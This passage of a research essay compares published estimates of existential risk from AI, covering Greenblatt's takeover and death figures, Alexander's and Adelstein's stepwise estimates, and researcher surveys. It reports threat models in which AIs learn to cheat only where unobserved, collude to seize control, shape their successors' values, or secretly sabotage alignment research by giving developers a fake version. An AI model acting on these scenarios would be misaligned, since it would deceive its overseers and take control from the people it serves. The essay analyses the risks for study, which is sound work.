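Unlike Greenblatt's definition, which depends on how the AIs got their power, the reader's depends on what is left for people. Both could expect families to live comfortably on Earth while machines own the galaxy, but only the reader would call that a catastrophe.

### Why he expects AIs to seize power

Greenblatt expects AI systems to fully automate AI research around 2030 or 2031. The following year might bring four or five years' worth of progress at the current pace. Like Christiano, he worries about AIs that learn to chase reward. When developers catch a system cheating, they train it to stop, which teaches it some honesty but may also teach it to cheat only where nobody can tell. As AIs do more of the research, people understand less about what the next generation of AIs is learning.

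Eventually the systems run companies, factories and robots. One of them may find that seizing control is the surest way to get a high score, and others join in because they have similar training and are used to working in teams. In another version, only the AIs that train the next model need to cooperate. They give it values that suit them, and it takes over later. Greenblatt thinks events will probably be messier than any of these stories.

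Greenblatt can also imagine developers handling all this well. He fears a situation that is "totally manageable but brutally mismanaged", in which the United States and China both see serious incidents but carry on because each fears losing the race. Rivalry between states would then help cause the AI takeover. He counts this outcome as takeover, but another author could classify some of Greenblatt's 35 to 40 percentage points as structural.

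### How many people would die

Greenblatt estimates that a takeover would kill about half of the people alive at the time, in expectation, with about a 25% chance of extinction. Christiano likewise put the chance of takeover at 22%, half of which was for futures in which most people die.

The biggest danger in Greenblatt's estimate is industrial growth. AIs might build so many factories and power plants that the oceans boil, and if they had all the power and no reason to protect people, everyone would die. But he thinks protecting people would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, so the AIs would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach in space. Even a very weak motive to keep people alive might therefore be enough for the AIs to protect them.

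He gives an 85% chance that the AIs would have such a motive. They might care about humans a little, or they might expect a reward from someone who does, such as aliens they meet later. He also includes *acausal trade*, in which two parties that can never communicate do each other favours because each predicts that the other will. He then gives a 20% chance that a weak motive wouldn't be enough. The AIs might be too impatient to accept a month's delay, or several of them might be in an industrial race where any that slowed down would fall behind. They might also never get around to protecting people. Weak motives would therefore protect people in about 70% of takeovers (0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68). He adjusts this slightly for AIs that care a lot about humans and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly.

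| Cause of death, given takeover | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large fraction of people die, including the extinction cases |
| AIs that want to kill people or alter them drastically | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if industry doesn't kill everyone | 5% | About 25% of people in expectation |

The extinction figures add up to a little under 25%. In the other 75% of takeovers, he expects about 35% of people to die, so the expected share of people killed in a takeover is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 51%.

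Shlegeris said he mostly agreed with these estimates. Combining his chance of takeover with Greenblatt's chance of extinction gives:

P(takeover within ten years, then extinction) = 0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 9%

Neither man has stated this 9% himself. Greenblatt counts any extinction that a takeover causes within the following 300 years, so the 9% is not the chance of extinction within ten years. Critch's figure for early loss of control is also 35%, but all of those cases end in extinction.

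The 85% is the weakest part of the calculation. A reader on Redwood Research's site accepted the form of the argument but put the chance of even slight concern for humans at no more than 10 to 15%. The reader argued that if developers could make an AI's concern for people survive as it became superintelligent, they would probably have prevented the takeover too. With 12% instead of 85%, industry would threaten people in about 90% of takeovers rather than about 30%.

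Another critic pointed out that a billionth of the reachable universe may still be a galaxy. Someone who values a peach at five dollars and an apple at five cents doesn't spend 1% of their fruit budget on apples, and an AI that slightly prefers to keep humans alive might still choose the galaxy. Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, in which an agent accepts small losses to leave existing beings alone. He thought most humans wouldn't kill an alien species to gain one more galaxy. This answers the objection only if AIs care in the same way, and human behaviour is weak evidence that they will.

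A third reader expected more deaths from the takeover itself, because an AI with enough robots to rebuild could start a nuclear war. Greenblatt thought such a war would probably kill less than a quarter of humanity, and noted that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless. But coup leaders usually want a population to govern, and AIs may have no use for one. Greenblatt conceded that mass killing might help an AI more than it helps human coup leaders.

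Greenblatt doesn't think these disagreements should change what people do. Even if everyone survived, humanity would have lost its power and most of its future, so all 35 to 40 percentage points count as existential catastrophe under this report's definition.

### The argument from aligned advisers

Greenblatt's estimate for the gradual path is low because he thinks people would use aligned AI to avoid it. He assumes that developers have solved *single-single alignment*, meaning they can make one AI system faithfully serve one person. People would then ask their AIs where a proposed law or company structure would lead, and would choose something else if it would cost humans all their power.

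Greenblatt expects people to stay formally in charge of organisations and to have AI representatives looking after their interests. A board member might never read the accounts, but her AI would, and would tell her if the board was losing control of the company. She could then vote to change course. If a few organisations escaped control anyway, everyone else could use the courts against them. He expects shareholders and politicians to protect their power out of self-interest, so this doesn't require people to be generous or to cooperate.

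He allowed for some exceptions. Good advice might not solve problems that require people to coordinate, and an AI that served an organisation's written mission rather than the people in it could be dangerous.

A defender of the paper replied that Greenblatt was overestimating how much control individuals have even now. The defender argued that chief executives and prime ministers get money and status but in return mostly do what keeps the company or the state growing, and so asked who the "we" consulting the AIs would be.

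The defender also said, without explaining why, that the idea of an AI both wise and aligned to a single person is incoherent. One possible reason is that a wise adviser must sometimes refuse a client's request, which an aligned one would not do. But lawyers and doctors can give unwelcome advice and still serve their clients, so the idea seems difficult rather than incoherent.

The defender's example of what might happen is more persuasive. A citizen asks an AI whether people are gradually losing power. The AI says yes, and adds that only a massive reform of the government would help. But it can't advise on anything that might destabilise the government, because that would be illegal and other AIs loyal to the government are watching. It offers some tips on mental health instead.

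The example shows that ordinary people could lose power while knowing exactly what was happening to them. This is less of a problem for the people who run that government, because they could ask the same question and carry out the reform themselves. Greenblatt similarly doubted that very powerful people would fail to ask for advice until their own organisations had deceived them.

Another critic thought that even leaders would have no time for advice, for the same reason that Critch's boards can't slow down. Greenblatt replied that people could let their AIs make all the decisions, as long as people eventually decided how to spend the profits. That removes most of the delay if the AIs are loyal.

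### A cautious developer and an incautious one

The same critic proposed a simple model in which two teams of humans and AIs compete, and whichever has more power at the end of the week survives. The humans on the first team tell their AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The humans on the second team give the same instruction but add that they must stay in charge. The critic predicted that the first team would win and that its humans would no longer be in control.

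Greenblatt accepted a modified version of this model with two AI companies. The people at the incautious company want AIs descended from theirs to hold power. The cautious company wants its own people to control as much as possible, and is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind the other to three months ahead.

If alignment is already solved, caution puts a company at almost no disadvantage. Its AI can seek power in all the same ways as its rival's and consult people only on how to use the resources in the long run, so the company wins about half the time.

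If alignment isn't solved, Greenblatt supposes that the cautious company stops for a month to work on it and has a 50% chance of success. It now wins the race only if it starts more than a month ahead, which happens in two cases out of six:

P(people stay in control) = 2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6

Dividing the possible leads into six one-month bands accounts for the other five-sixths of the futures. In three bands, the incautious company is ahead from the start and would win anyway. In one, the cautious company loses its lead during the pause. In the last two, the cautious company wins the race, but its alignment work fails half the time, which adds one more sixth.

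Greenblatt doesn't think this ending is gradual disempowerment. In his view, people lose because the cautious company failed to align its AI and nobody at the other company cared about staying in control. Yet only one of the five bad sixths is purely a technical failure. In three, the incautious company's people get the rule by AI that they wanted, which is close to what Critch calls successionism. Both competition and the difficulty of alignment are to blame for the remaining sixth, which is lost to the pause.

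The argument therefore depends mostly on the assumption about the incautious company. In the critic's original version, its people didn't ask to stay in charge. Greenblatt's advisers would help in that case, because a loyal AI would point out the omission before anyone lost control, but they wouldn't help if the people didn't want to keep control.

The two also differed over how long safety would require sacrifices. Greenblatt thinks a developer mostly has to make them once, after which AIs that want to stay aligned can do the safety work for their successors. The critic expected owners to be tempted to take new risks with each generation. An obedient AI might tell its owner that it can build a successor that will win the competition but has only a 90% chance of being aligned, and the owner might accept. If the risks are independent, an owner who accepts seven such offers has about a 48%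 chance (0.9⁷) of still being in control. The obedient AIs in this example gave honest advice and the owner took the risks to keep up with rivals, so the critic could reasonably call the result structural, though Greenblatt would probably call it a misaligned takeover.

### Which people keep their power

The argument from advisers is strongest as a reason to doubt that all humans would lose power together. It is a much weaker reason to think that people who don't already have power would be protected. One participant argued, much as Duvenaud does, that people would lose their jobs to cheaper machines.

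Greenblatt didn't dispute this. He thought everyone might soon be out of work, and said the typical person shouldn't find his argument reassuring. He claimed that the few people who kept control could support everyone else very cheaply, since food for all of humanity costs only about 1% of the world's output. The participant answered that power might end up with one to three people, perhaps immortal ones, which Greenblatt's argument doesn't rule out.

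Greenblatt also listed dangers that he would not call disempowerment, including coups by humans, careless use of resources in space, and people going crazy under the influence of very persuasive AI. He thought it quite plausible that, even without misalignment, conflict during very rapid AI progress would kill more than half of humanity. Christiano's 46% includes dangers like these, so under Christiano's broader definition, takeover might make up a much smaller share of Greenblatt's total too.

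The argument also depends on AIs that serve individual people, and in the 2026 interview Greenblatt doubted that companies were building them. He agreed with his host, Dwarkesh Patel, that Anthropic's document on how its AI, Claude, should behave doesn't make Claude the user's advocate. He would prefer an AI that represents its user as a lawyer does, and thought OpenAI's stated approach was closer to that. But he also saw a danger in such loyalty, because a government staffed by perfectly loyal AIs would have no employees to refuse or report a villainous order.

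Greenblatt was also less sure that people would heed a warning. Aligned AIs might tell a company that they can't make the next generation safe in time. The company might conclude that the AIs' training data contained too many stories about doom, and train them to be more optimistic. In 2025 he had found it hard to believe that people with truthful advisers would fail to consult them. In his 2026 example, the company consults the AIs but then makes their advice worthless by retraining them.

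That leaves problems nobody can solve alone. In the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one reader argued that an AI acting as an extension of its user would prevent gradual disempowerment. Greenblatt agreed, but pointed out that the paper didn't. A co-author confirmed this, and said even perfectly aligned AI representatives might not solve important collective problems in people's favour.

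The co-author gave the example of a group of small states in an arms race, each with a superhumanly capable AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate peace. Or they might race to make threats they can't take back, and the states with weaker diplomats might reject any complicated deal for fear that it would eventually take away their power. The co-author thought the disagreement depended on whether such problems become easier or harder when everyone gets smarter at once, and was not certain of the answer.

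## Scott Alexander and Bentham's Bulldog: estimates built from conditional steps

Unlike Greenblatt, Scott Alexander and Matthew Adelstein have each given a number for what could still go wrong if misaligned AIs don't take over. Both are bloggers, not laboratory researchers. They publish the steps behind their totals, so a reader who disagrees with one of the numbers can replace it and recalculate the total.

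Alexander writes Astral Codex Ten and worked on *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. Adelstein writes about philosophy as Bentham's Bulldog, and the Doom Debates podcast gives his real name in *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%* (2026). He was studying philosophy at the University of Michigan when the host, Liron Shapira, first debated him, in *God vs. AI Doom* (2025).

### Alexander's two steps

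Alexander (2026), in *My AI Opinions*, builds his estimate around a *point of no return*, after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. AI might reach this point by becoming able to kill everyone at once, or by controlling so much of the government and the economy that people could no longer agree to change course. In the scenario he thinks most likely, AI can do 90% of knowledge jobs by 2031 and passes the point of no return in the late 2030s or early 2040s.

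He gives a 20% chance that the first AIs past this point will want to eliminate humanity. He would raise that to 50% if companies took only the care that ordinary commercial incentives reward. Today's models already cheat on tasks, and human-like values are a tiny fraction of all possible values. But he also finds language models surprisingly friendly, and they seem to know what people value.

His main reason for the lower figure is that AI may solve alignment for us. An AI no smarter than a top human researcher might be able to do this, because a company could run millions of copies of it for what would feel to them like centuries. If such an AI arrives before the dangerous systems, it could make them safe. A misaligned AI might fail at this work on purpose. But it would want its successor to share its aims, so it would have to do the research properly and give its developers a fake version.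 Alexander thinks the developers could plausibly catch this.

If the AIs don't eliminate humanity, he sees "an additional 30% chance" that something else permanently curtails human potential. That 30% applies to the remaining 80 futures in a hundred:

P(elimination or curtailed potential) = 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.44

The sum is correct only if every AI that wants to eliminate humanity succeeds, which is nearly true given how Alexander defines the point of no return. If one in ten of these AIs never succeeded, the total would be 18 + 0.82 × 30, or about 43%.

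Alexander reports a p(doom) of 20%, which excludes 24 percentage points that would count under a definition of catastrophe about as broad as Christiano's. On that definition, his estimate is 44%, close to Christiano's 46%.

His two figures for hostile AI also show how safety work can change the split. If companies did only what ordinary incentives require and the 30% stayed the same, the total would be 50 + 0.5 × 30, or 65%, and other paths would make up 23% of it. Present efforts prevent hostile AI in 30 of every hundred futures, but 9 of those 30 go wrong in some other way. The total therefore falls by only 21 points, to 44%, and the share from other paths rises to 55% (24/44).

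### What the 24 points contain

Alexander names several things that could ruin the future even if no AI tries to eliminate humanity. A partly misaligned AI could limit humanity for its own reasons, or an aligned one could serve a regime with abhorrent values. A pathogen or nuclear war could also strike while people are still developing superintelligence. He gives no separate estimate for any of these and doesn't list competition among many AI systems.

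A partly misaligned AI that rules people without killing them has still taken over. If such AIs account for more than 2 of the 24 points, takeover makes up more than half of Alexander's 44, and the impression that he fears other things more is wrong. For example, if each of the four causes gets 6 points, takeover accounts for 26 of the 44, or 59%. The structural share is then 14% if nuclear war counts as structural and zero if it doesn't. It arguably counts, because Alexander expects nuclear war on the grounds that countries about to lose the AI race might bomb those about to win.

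He also expects companies, governments and factions within governments to be tempted to make a superintelligence loyal to themselves. He has tried to imagine a company's leaders doing this but can't construct a scenario that works. The chief executive would need help from some of the alignment team, and from the security staff who should notice unauthorised changes to the AI's values. He compares this to a hospital chief getting doctors to murder his political enemies and pass the deaths off as medical errors. Such plots are possible, but rare and hard to organise.

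The comparison is weaker than it looks. A hospital chief needs doctors because nobody else can treat the patients. In the future Alexander considers most likely, AIs as good as the top human researchers work on alignment from the early 2030s, years before the point of no return. By then a chief executive might need very few human accomplices.

Alexander finds a government coup scarier, though he thinks the American public would have many chances to discover and stop one. He also expects most successful coups to turn out fine, because in a world of plenty a completely secure dictator would have no reason to be brutal except sadism, and most people are not that sadistic. Once humanity spreads to other stars, most people would also live too far away for him to control, since his orders couldn't travel faster than light.

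People who seize the world are not a random sample of humanity, though, and a ruler doesn't have to be cruel to curtail human potential. He could keep everyone comfortable and forbid them ever to choose another government. Settlers could travel too far away for him to command, but an AI loyal to him could go with them on their ship and keep them under control. Alexander's view of dictators helps explain why his estimate isn't higher, since anyone who counts every permanent dictatorship as an existential catastrophe would have to include the comfortable ones.

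He is also fairly hopeful about pathogens. He expects companies to train their closed models hard not to help make them, and governments to ban open models after the first frightening incident. Most of his arguments in this part of the essay are for a lower risk, yet the 24 points are still more than his figure for hostile AI. Partial misalignment may explain why, though he lists it as a cause without arguing how likely it is.

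Alexander's only number for something like structural collapse is for a world that has stopped developing AI. He says that in a 30-year pause, humanity would have a 5% chance of destroying itself with bioweapons, 5% with nuclear weapons, and 5% through a "complexity catastrophe" in which society declines into oblivion. He calls these "fake numbers", and none is part of the 44%. He treats people's loss of control over the economy mainly as a route to the point of no return, after which the outcome depends on the AIs' goals. Critch's story, in which obedient machines gradually starve everyone, does not obviously fit this scheme.

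Alexander also puts the chance of a well-designed pause between the United States and China at about 40%. If such a pause removed all the danger, his 20% estimate should fall to 12%. He leaves it at 20%, partly because a pause is more likely in worlds that would have gone well anyway, and partly because he thinks it would mostly postpone the danger. He suspects the right figure is a few points below 20% with the chance of a pause included and a few points above 20% without a pause. He rounds both to 20%, and admits that he may be attached to a number that sounds neither too high nor too low.

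### Adelstein's five steps

Adelstein's estimate comes from his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book argues that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will die. Adelstein replies that any one of five things could prevent this, so all five would have to fail for everyone to die. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares also work, went through the steps with Adelstein before publishing a rebuttal, *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*.

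| What could prevent catastrophe | Chance that it does | Chance that it fails | Futures still in danger, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% | 90 |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 30% | 27 |
| Researchers find better methods in time | 70% | 30% | 8.1 |
| A near miss frightens people into shutting AI down | 60% | 40% | 3.2 |
| The AI is unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 80% | 2.6 |

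Each percentage is conditional on everything above it having failed. Multiplied out:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.026

The 10% in the top row covers the whole future and includes a permanent worldwide ban. Adelstein is optimistic about ordinary training because current models are mostly friendly and developers can train them in many situations. If training isn't enough, he expects researchers to inspect models' reasoning, test them with staged chances to misbehave and build lie detectors. They could also use weaker AIs to work on the problem.

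He thinks a misaligned AI would probably do something alarming while it wanted power but couldn't yet take it. He told Harms that the first murder by an AI might be alarming enough. In the last row, a superintelligence might fail because it needed experiments that it couldn't hide, or because there was no easy way to kill everyone. He used to give it a 70% chance of succeeding, which made the product 2.3%. He raised that chance to 80% after learning that an advanced model could probably run on a personal computer.

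Adelstein calls the result insane, meaning that nobody should accept such a risk, and he wants more people to work on alignment. He uses the chain mainly to argue that catastrophe is not nearly certain. He points out that even if each of the five safeguards had a 90% chance of failing, all five would fail only 59% of the time, and at 80% each, about a third of the time.

Outside the chain, Adelstein gives about an 8% chance that people will use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways in the near future. If the two figures don't overlap, his total is 10.6%, and 75% of it lies outside misaligned takeover. Harms reads the 8% as misuse, and complains that the steps don't deal properly with people being gradually disempowered, outcompeted, or driven to give up their humanity to keep up. Adelstein's structural share may therefore be zero. Adelstein also thinks that most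 of the value humanity stands to lose will be lost in futures that are merely much worse than they could have been, which neither figure includes.

### Do long chains give answers that are too low?

The standard objection to this method is best known from a forecast of the 2016 Republican primaries. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the nomination. He listed six stages that Trump had to survive and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to just under 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 75%. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) records that Yudkowsky named this error the *multiple-stage fallacy* while the race was still going on.

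Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* distinguishes several mistakes. People forget to make each probability conditional on the earlier stages. Even when they remember, they don't change their minds enough, because imagining that Trump has won four stages is much less shocking than watching him do it. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also dislike extreme probabilities, so they give each stage a moderate one, and with enough stages almost anything will look unlikely.

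Adelstein answered the objection in his review. He agreed that people make this mistake, but said they also make the opposite one, accepting a long argument without multiplying the probabilities of its parts. He had made every figure conditional on the earlier safeguards failing. He also thought his case differed from Silver's, because a candidate who survives the first few stages will very probably survive the rest, whereas a misaligned AI that has given no warning might still be unable to kill everyone.

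If the conditional probabilities are right, their product is too, however many there are. The dispute is therefore about whether Adelstein's numbers are really conditional on the earlier failures, and his two 70% figures for alignment are the ones to check.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 75% chance that alignment is easy and a 25% chance that it is hard. In an easy world, ordinary training works 90% of the time, and so do better methods. In a hard world, each works 10% of the time. Before anyone has tried anything, both have a 70% chance of working, just as in Adelstein's table. But once ordinary training has failed, the world is probably a hard one. The chance that it is hard rises from 25% to 75%, and the chance that better methods will work drops from 70% to 30%. Putting that into the chain gives:

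0.9 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.060

The risk more than doubles. Adelstein could reply that he started with more confidence in the better methods, say 90%, and had already lowered it to 70%. Harms doubts that he did, because one of Adelstein's reasons for optimism about these methods is that reinforcement learning can direct an AI's drives, and the chain reaches this step only if that has already failed.

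Harms also splits the 60% for a near miss into five steps: an AI does something scary, people notice, they unite against it, they win, and they ban the technology more or less permanently. At 80% for each step, the chance of stopping the catastrophe is about 33%. But Harms commits the fallacy himself here, because he gives every step a moderate probability and multiplies them as if they were independent. People who have noticed a murderous AI and united against it have a good chance of winning. Still, Adelstein's only precedent is the reaction against nuclear power after Chernobyl, which doesn't support a 60% chance of a lasting worldwide ban. Harms points out that many countries kept their reactors running and some are building more.

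If both corrections are right, the chain gives about 10% instead of 2.6%. That is still far from near-certainty, so Adelstein's case against the book still holds. But his split no longer does, because with 10 percentage points for misaligned AI and 8 for everything else, the share outside takeover falls from 75% to 44%.

Splitting an estimate into steps can also raise it. Harms imagines someone who asks, for each of the hundred years starting in 2026, whether humanity survives superintelligence that year. Even a 99% chance of survival each year implies a 63% chance of extinction over the whole period. He thinks Adelstein should drop the five steps and ask only whether anyone will build superintelligence and, if so, whether it will turn out fine. He thinks that anyone who puts the risk below 5%, given that someone has built it, is overconfident or uninformed. Adelstein's estimates imply a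 risk of 2.9% on that condition (2.6/0.9).

Shapira made the same objection in the podcast debate. His own estimate is 50%, but he and Adelstein agreed that a global pause might be necessary, according to Doom Debates.

### Two totals, four times apart

The objection applies much less to Alexander's estimate, because it has only two steps. But nobody can check what went into his 20% the way Harms checked Adelstein's chain.

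| Percentage points | Alexander | Adelstein |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | 20 | 2.6 |
| Everything else | 24 | About 8 |
| **Total** | **44** | **About 10.6** |
| **Share outside misaligned AI** | **55%** | **About 75%** |

On these figures, both men place more than half of the risk outside misaligned takeover, though their totals differ by a factor of four. The rows don't match exactly, because Adelstein's figure for misaligned AI includes systems that disempower people without killing them, while Alexander counts those cases somewhere in his 24 points. Alexander's 55% is therefore an upper limit on the share outside takeover.

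Alexander and Adelstein disagree less about alignment than the top row suggests. Alexander puts the chance of hostile AI at 50% if companies did nothing special and at 20% with present efforts. Adelstein gives ordinary training a 30% chance of failing, which better methods reduce to 9%. At this stage Alexander's risk is only about twice Adelstein's. Most of the remaining gap comes from Adelstein's last two safeguards, which together cut his figure by another two-thirds. Alexander has no such steps, because by definition people can't stop an AI that has passed the point of no return. He gives a 50% chance that a disaster or near-disaster before that point will scare people as much as the September 11 attacks did, but his 20% already has to account for any benefit from that scare.

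## Surveys that put the same question to many researchers

Alexander's and Adelstein's estimates are hard to compare because each chose his own categories. A survey avoids this problem by giving everyone the same categories. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett made the most direct attempt in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). In August 2020 they sent a questionnaire to 135 researchers, mostly at AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 answered.

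Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimate how likely each of five scenarios was to have been the cause, with a sixth option for everything else. Because the answers are conditional on a catastrophe, someone who thinks the risk is 1% could give the same answers as someone who thinks it is 90%.

| Scenario | What happens | Type of path |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | One AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world | Single-system takeover |
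| Influence-seeking AIs | Training accidentally produces many AIs that seek influence; they later fail catastrophically, and humans die out or lose all influence over the future | Takeover by many systems |
| Easy-to-measure goals | AIs pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humans permanently lose some influence | Takeover or structural |
| War | AI makes a war between humans so much worse that it becomes an existential catastrophe | Structural or deliberate harm |
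| Misuse | People deliberately use AI to cause the catastrophe, outside a war of that kind | Misuse |

The scenarios about influence-seeking and easy-to-measure goals come from Christiano's "What failure looks like".

Only the scenarios of easy-to-measure goals and war could count as structural, and both are doubtful. Clarke and colleagues group easy-to-measure goals with the takeover scenarios. They define war by its immediate cause, deliberate human action, so a takeover by many systems that begins with an arms race belongs under influence-seeking AIs rather than war.

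The list also has no scenario like Critch's Production Web, which he published the following year. A respondent who already feared something like it had to choose "other" or read the description of easy-to-measure goals broadly enough to include it.

### Similar medians from people who disagree

The median answer was between 10 and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "other". Although these medians are similar, almost none of the 75 respondents can have found all six options about equally likely. Someone who did would give each option about 17%, but 96% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least one scenario, so at most three could have held that view.

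An invented example shows how such medians can arise. Six researchers each give 50% to a different one of six options and 10% to each of the other five. Each option receives one answer of 50% and five of 10%, so all six have a median of 10% and an average of about 17%, even though each researcher thinks one option is five times as likely as any other.

Medians don't have to add up to 100%. The survey's six medians add up to between 70 and 82.5%. The median respondent gave a combined 50% to the three scenarios about misaligned AI, although the separate medians for those three add up to at most 37.5%.

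Clarke and colleagues measured the spread of the answers in several ways. They found that 89% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least two scenarios, and 64% did so for at least three. But every scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent. The middle half of the answers for "Superintelligence" ran from 5% to 20%, a range of 15 points. For the other options, that range was as wide as 31 points.

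They also calculated the average distance of the answers from the mean, which was between 9 and 18 points depending on the option. This distance would be zero if everyone agreed, and about 28 points if the respondents had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different option. The actual disagreement was roughly a third to two-thirds of that level.

The median respondent rated their confidence in their answers at 2, on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (the certainty one has about a fair die). Answers were also only weakly correlated between scenarios, so someone who worried about war did not reliably worry about misuse too. Clarke pointed out that the correlations might have been stronger if the survey had not asked people to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour.

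The averages, between 15 and 18% for each named scenario and 25% for "other", allow a rough estimate of the structural share. It is zero if war, easy-to-measure goals and "other" are all excluded, about 15% if only war counts as structural, and nearly a third if easy-to-measure goals count too. Adding all of "other" raises it above half, but that is generous because at least a few respondents used "other" for variations on the misaligned-AI scenarios. Most of the remaining suggestions had no public write-up at the time.

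Since their first year in the field, 69% of respondents had lowered their probability for "Superintelligence". They may have done so to make room for newer scenarios, without finding it less plausible. The conditional probabilities must add up to 100%, so anyone who gives some probability to a new scenario must take it from the old ones. Most of the other scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years or so.

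### Wording, overlap and who answered

The questionnaire defined an AI-caused catastrophe as any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. One reader noted that this seems to include a nuclear war in 2050 that happens because nobody has built an AI able to prevent it. The organisers replied that they had meant to include such cases and should have said so. They guessed that few participants had thought of the problem, but one respondent remembered being unsure how to handle it. Another reader objected to grouping catastrophes caused by too much AI with those caused by too little, since they call for opposite remedies. A respondent who took the definition literally would have had reason to give war a higher probability than one who didn't.

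Clarke and colleagues also thought in hindsight that naming only one scenario "Superintelligence" was probably a mistake, because the name refers to Bostrom's book of that title, which describes many scenarios.

Another commenter calculated from the results that work on cooperation would be about half as important as work on the harder forms of alignment. Clarke doubted that the figures could support this, because respondents were so uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and better cooperation might prevent a misaligned takeover as well as a war. The commenter answered that war and misuse don't seem to overlap much with the scenarios about misaligned AI. He is right about the definitions, which separate the scenarios by immediate cause. But slowing an arms race could also prevent takeovers that begin with one, and the survey doesn't estimate how many would.

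Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, which draws on an unpublished longer paper about the survey, notes that the respondents had made a career of AI safety or governance and were therefore already worried. Their median estimate of the total risk was still only about 10%, with individual answers from 0.1% to 100%. In another survey of AI safety researchers from about the same time, the median was 30% for catastrophe from AI systems that don't do what their operators intended. The gap suggests that estimates depend heavily on who replies and how the question is worded.

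People were also slightly more worried about the risks in their own field. Those in government and policy assigned more probability to war and misuse, while those in technical work assigned more to alignment failures. Astral Codex Ten describes the difference as something like 15% versus 10%. Inviting more policy researchers would therefore have produced a smaller share for takeover, even if nobody had changed their mind.

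The wide range of totals also makes any average of the splits misleading. Suppose one respondent sees a 1% risk of catastrophe and attributes all of it to war, while another sees a 60% risk and attributes all of it to takeover. Averaging their splits, as the survey does, gives war and takeover 50% each. Averaging their probabilities gives 0.5% for war and 30% for takeover, so takeover makes up 98% of the risk. Both calculations are correct, but the survey's averages give the same weight to someone who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely as to someone who expects it.

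Alexander was surprised that war and misuse did not rank highest. He argued that people could destroy the world with less advanced AI before anyone builds superintelligence, even if the theory about superintelligence is entirely right. This is a good reason to expect war and misuse to take a larger share only if one thinks such a disaster is fairly likely before superintelligence arrives. If superintelligence arrives soon, it can still be the greater danger.

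### The 2026 summit survey

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-only meeting for leaders in the field, surveyed the people who planned to attend. They published the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them. The median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

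The question did not mention AI or ask for a breakdown by path. The respondents' comments show that they also understood "disempowerment" differently. One did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence, even if the humans of today were gone. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. A third attributed most of the risk to the consequences of technological progress, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. A fourth expected competition between companies and countries to produce a superintelligence that humans couldn't control, a scenario that has a structural cause but ends in takeover.

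In a separate question, the survey's respondents rated whether people working on existential risk should devote more or fewer resources to each individual path, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). AI-enabled human takeover had the highest average, +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for it. Misaligned AI takeover averaged −0.14, a slight lean towards fewer resources. This came almost entirely from people who did not expect AGI until after 2032, while those who expected it sooner leaned towards more.

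These answers, like Duvenaud's remark about underfunding, are about where extra effort would help. They don't show that these leaders now think a dictator with an AI army is more likely than a rogue AI. Someone who gives misaligned takeover a 20% chance and human takeover 5% could still want the next recruit to work on preventing human takeover, if twenty people work on that and a thousand work on misaligned takeover. One respondent said their answers mainly reflected which problems seemed most neglected. Shlegeris posted his 35% for AI takeover in the discussion under these results.

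A critic in the same discussion doubted that the answers represented the field. He thought the organisers had largely invited people who share the outlook of one intellectual cluster, which accounts for perhaps 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety. Respected members of that cluster had written several widely read memos urging more work on human takeover, and the organisers had put them on the reading list. He argued that polling the attendees afterwards and presenting the result as the view of the field's leaders would mostly amplify what the attendees had just read.

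The critic also thought the resources question was confusing. Some respondents probably wanted more resources for every problem. Others may have assumed a fixed budget, so a negative score for misaligned takeover might only mean that they wanted to give more to other problems.

The organiser who replied agreed that the group was selected, which he considered fair for an event about existential risk, and that some talks and popular memos had stressed human takeover. But he thought the influence was smaller than the critic implied. The organisers had recommended particular memos only at first, and soon ranked them by attendees' votes. Memos about the dangers of AI that obeys its owners got many votes, while some of the initial recommendations got fewer. Many attendees would have thought about these questions long before, and many had probably filled in the survey before reading the memos, though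 he did not have full data on this. Comparing answers submitted before and after the memos went up would be a simple test.

The reply did not address which outlooks were missing. Another commenter listed five groups outside the main cluster, including academic machine learning researchers, campaigners for a pause, and a loosely defined group that studies the multi-agent and political side of safety. An attendee thought that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. The multi-agent group is the most likely to worry about multipolar failure, so its absence would affect the share of risk attributed to multipolar failure more than the total risk estimate.

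### Later surveys that come close to a split

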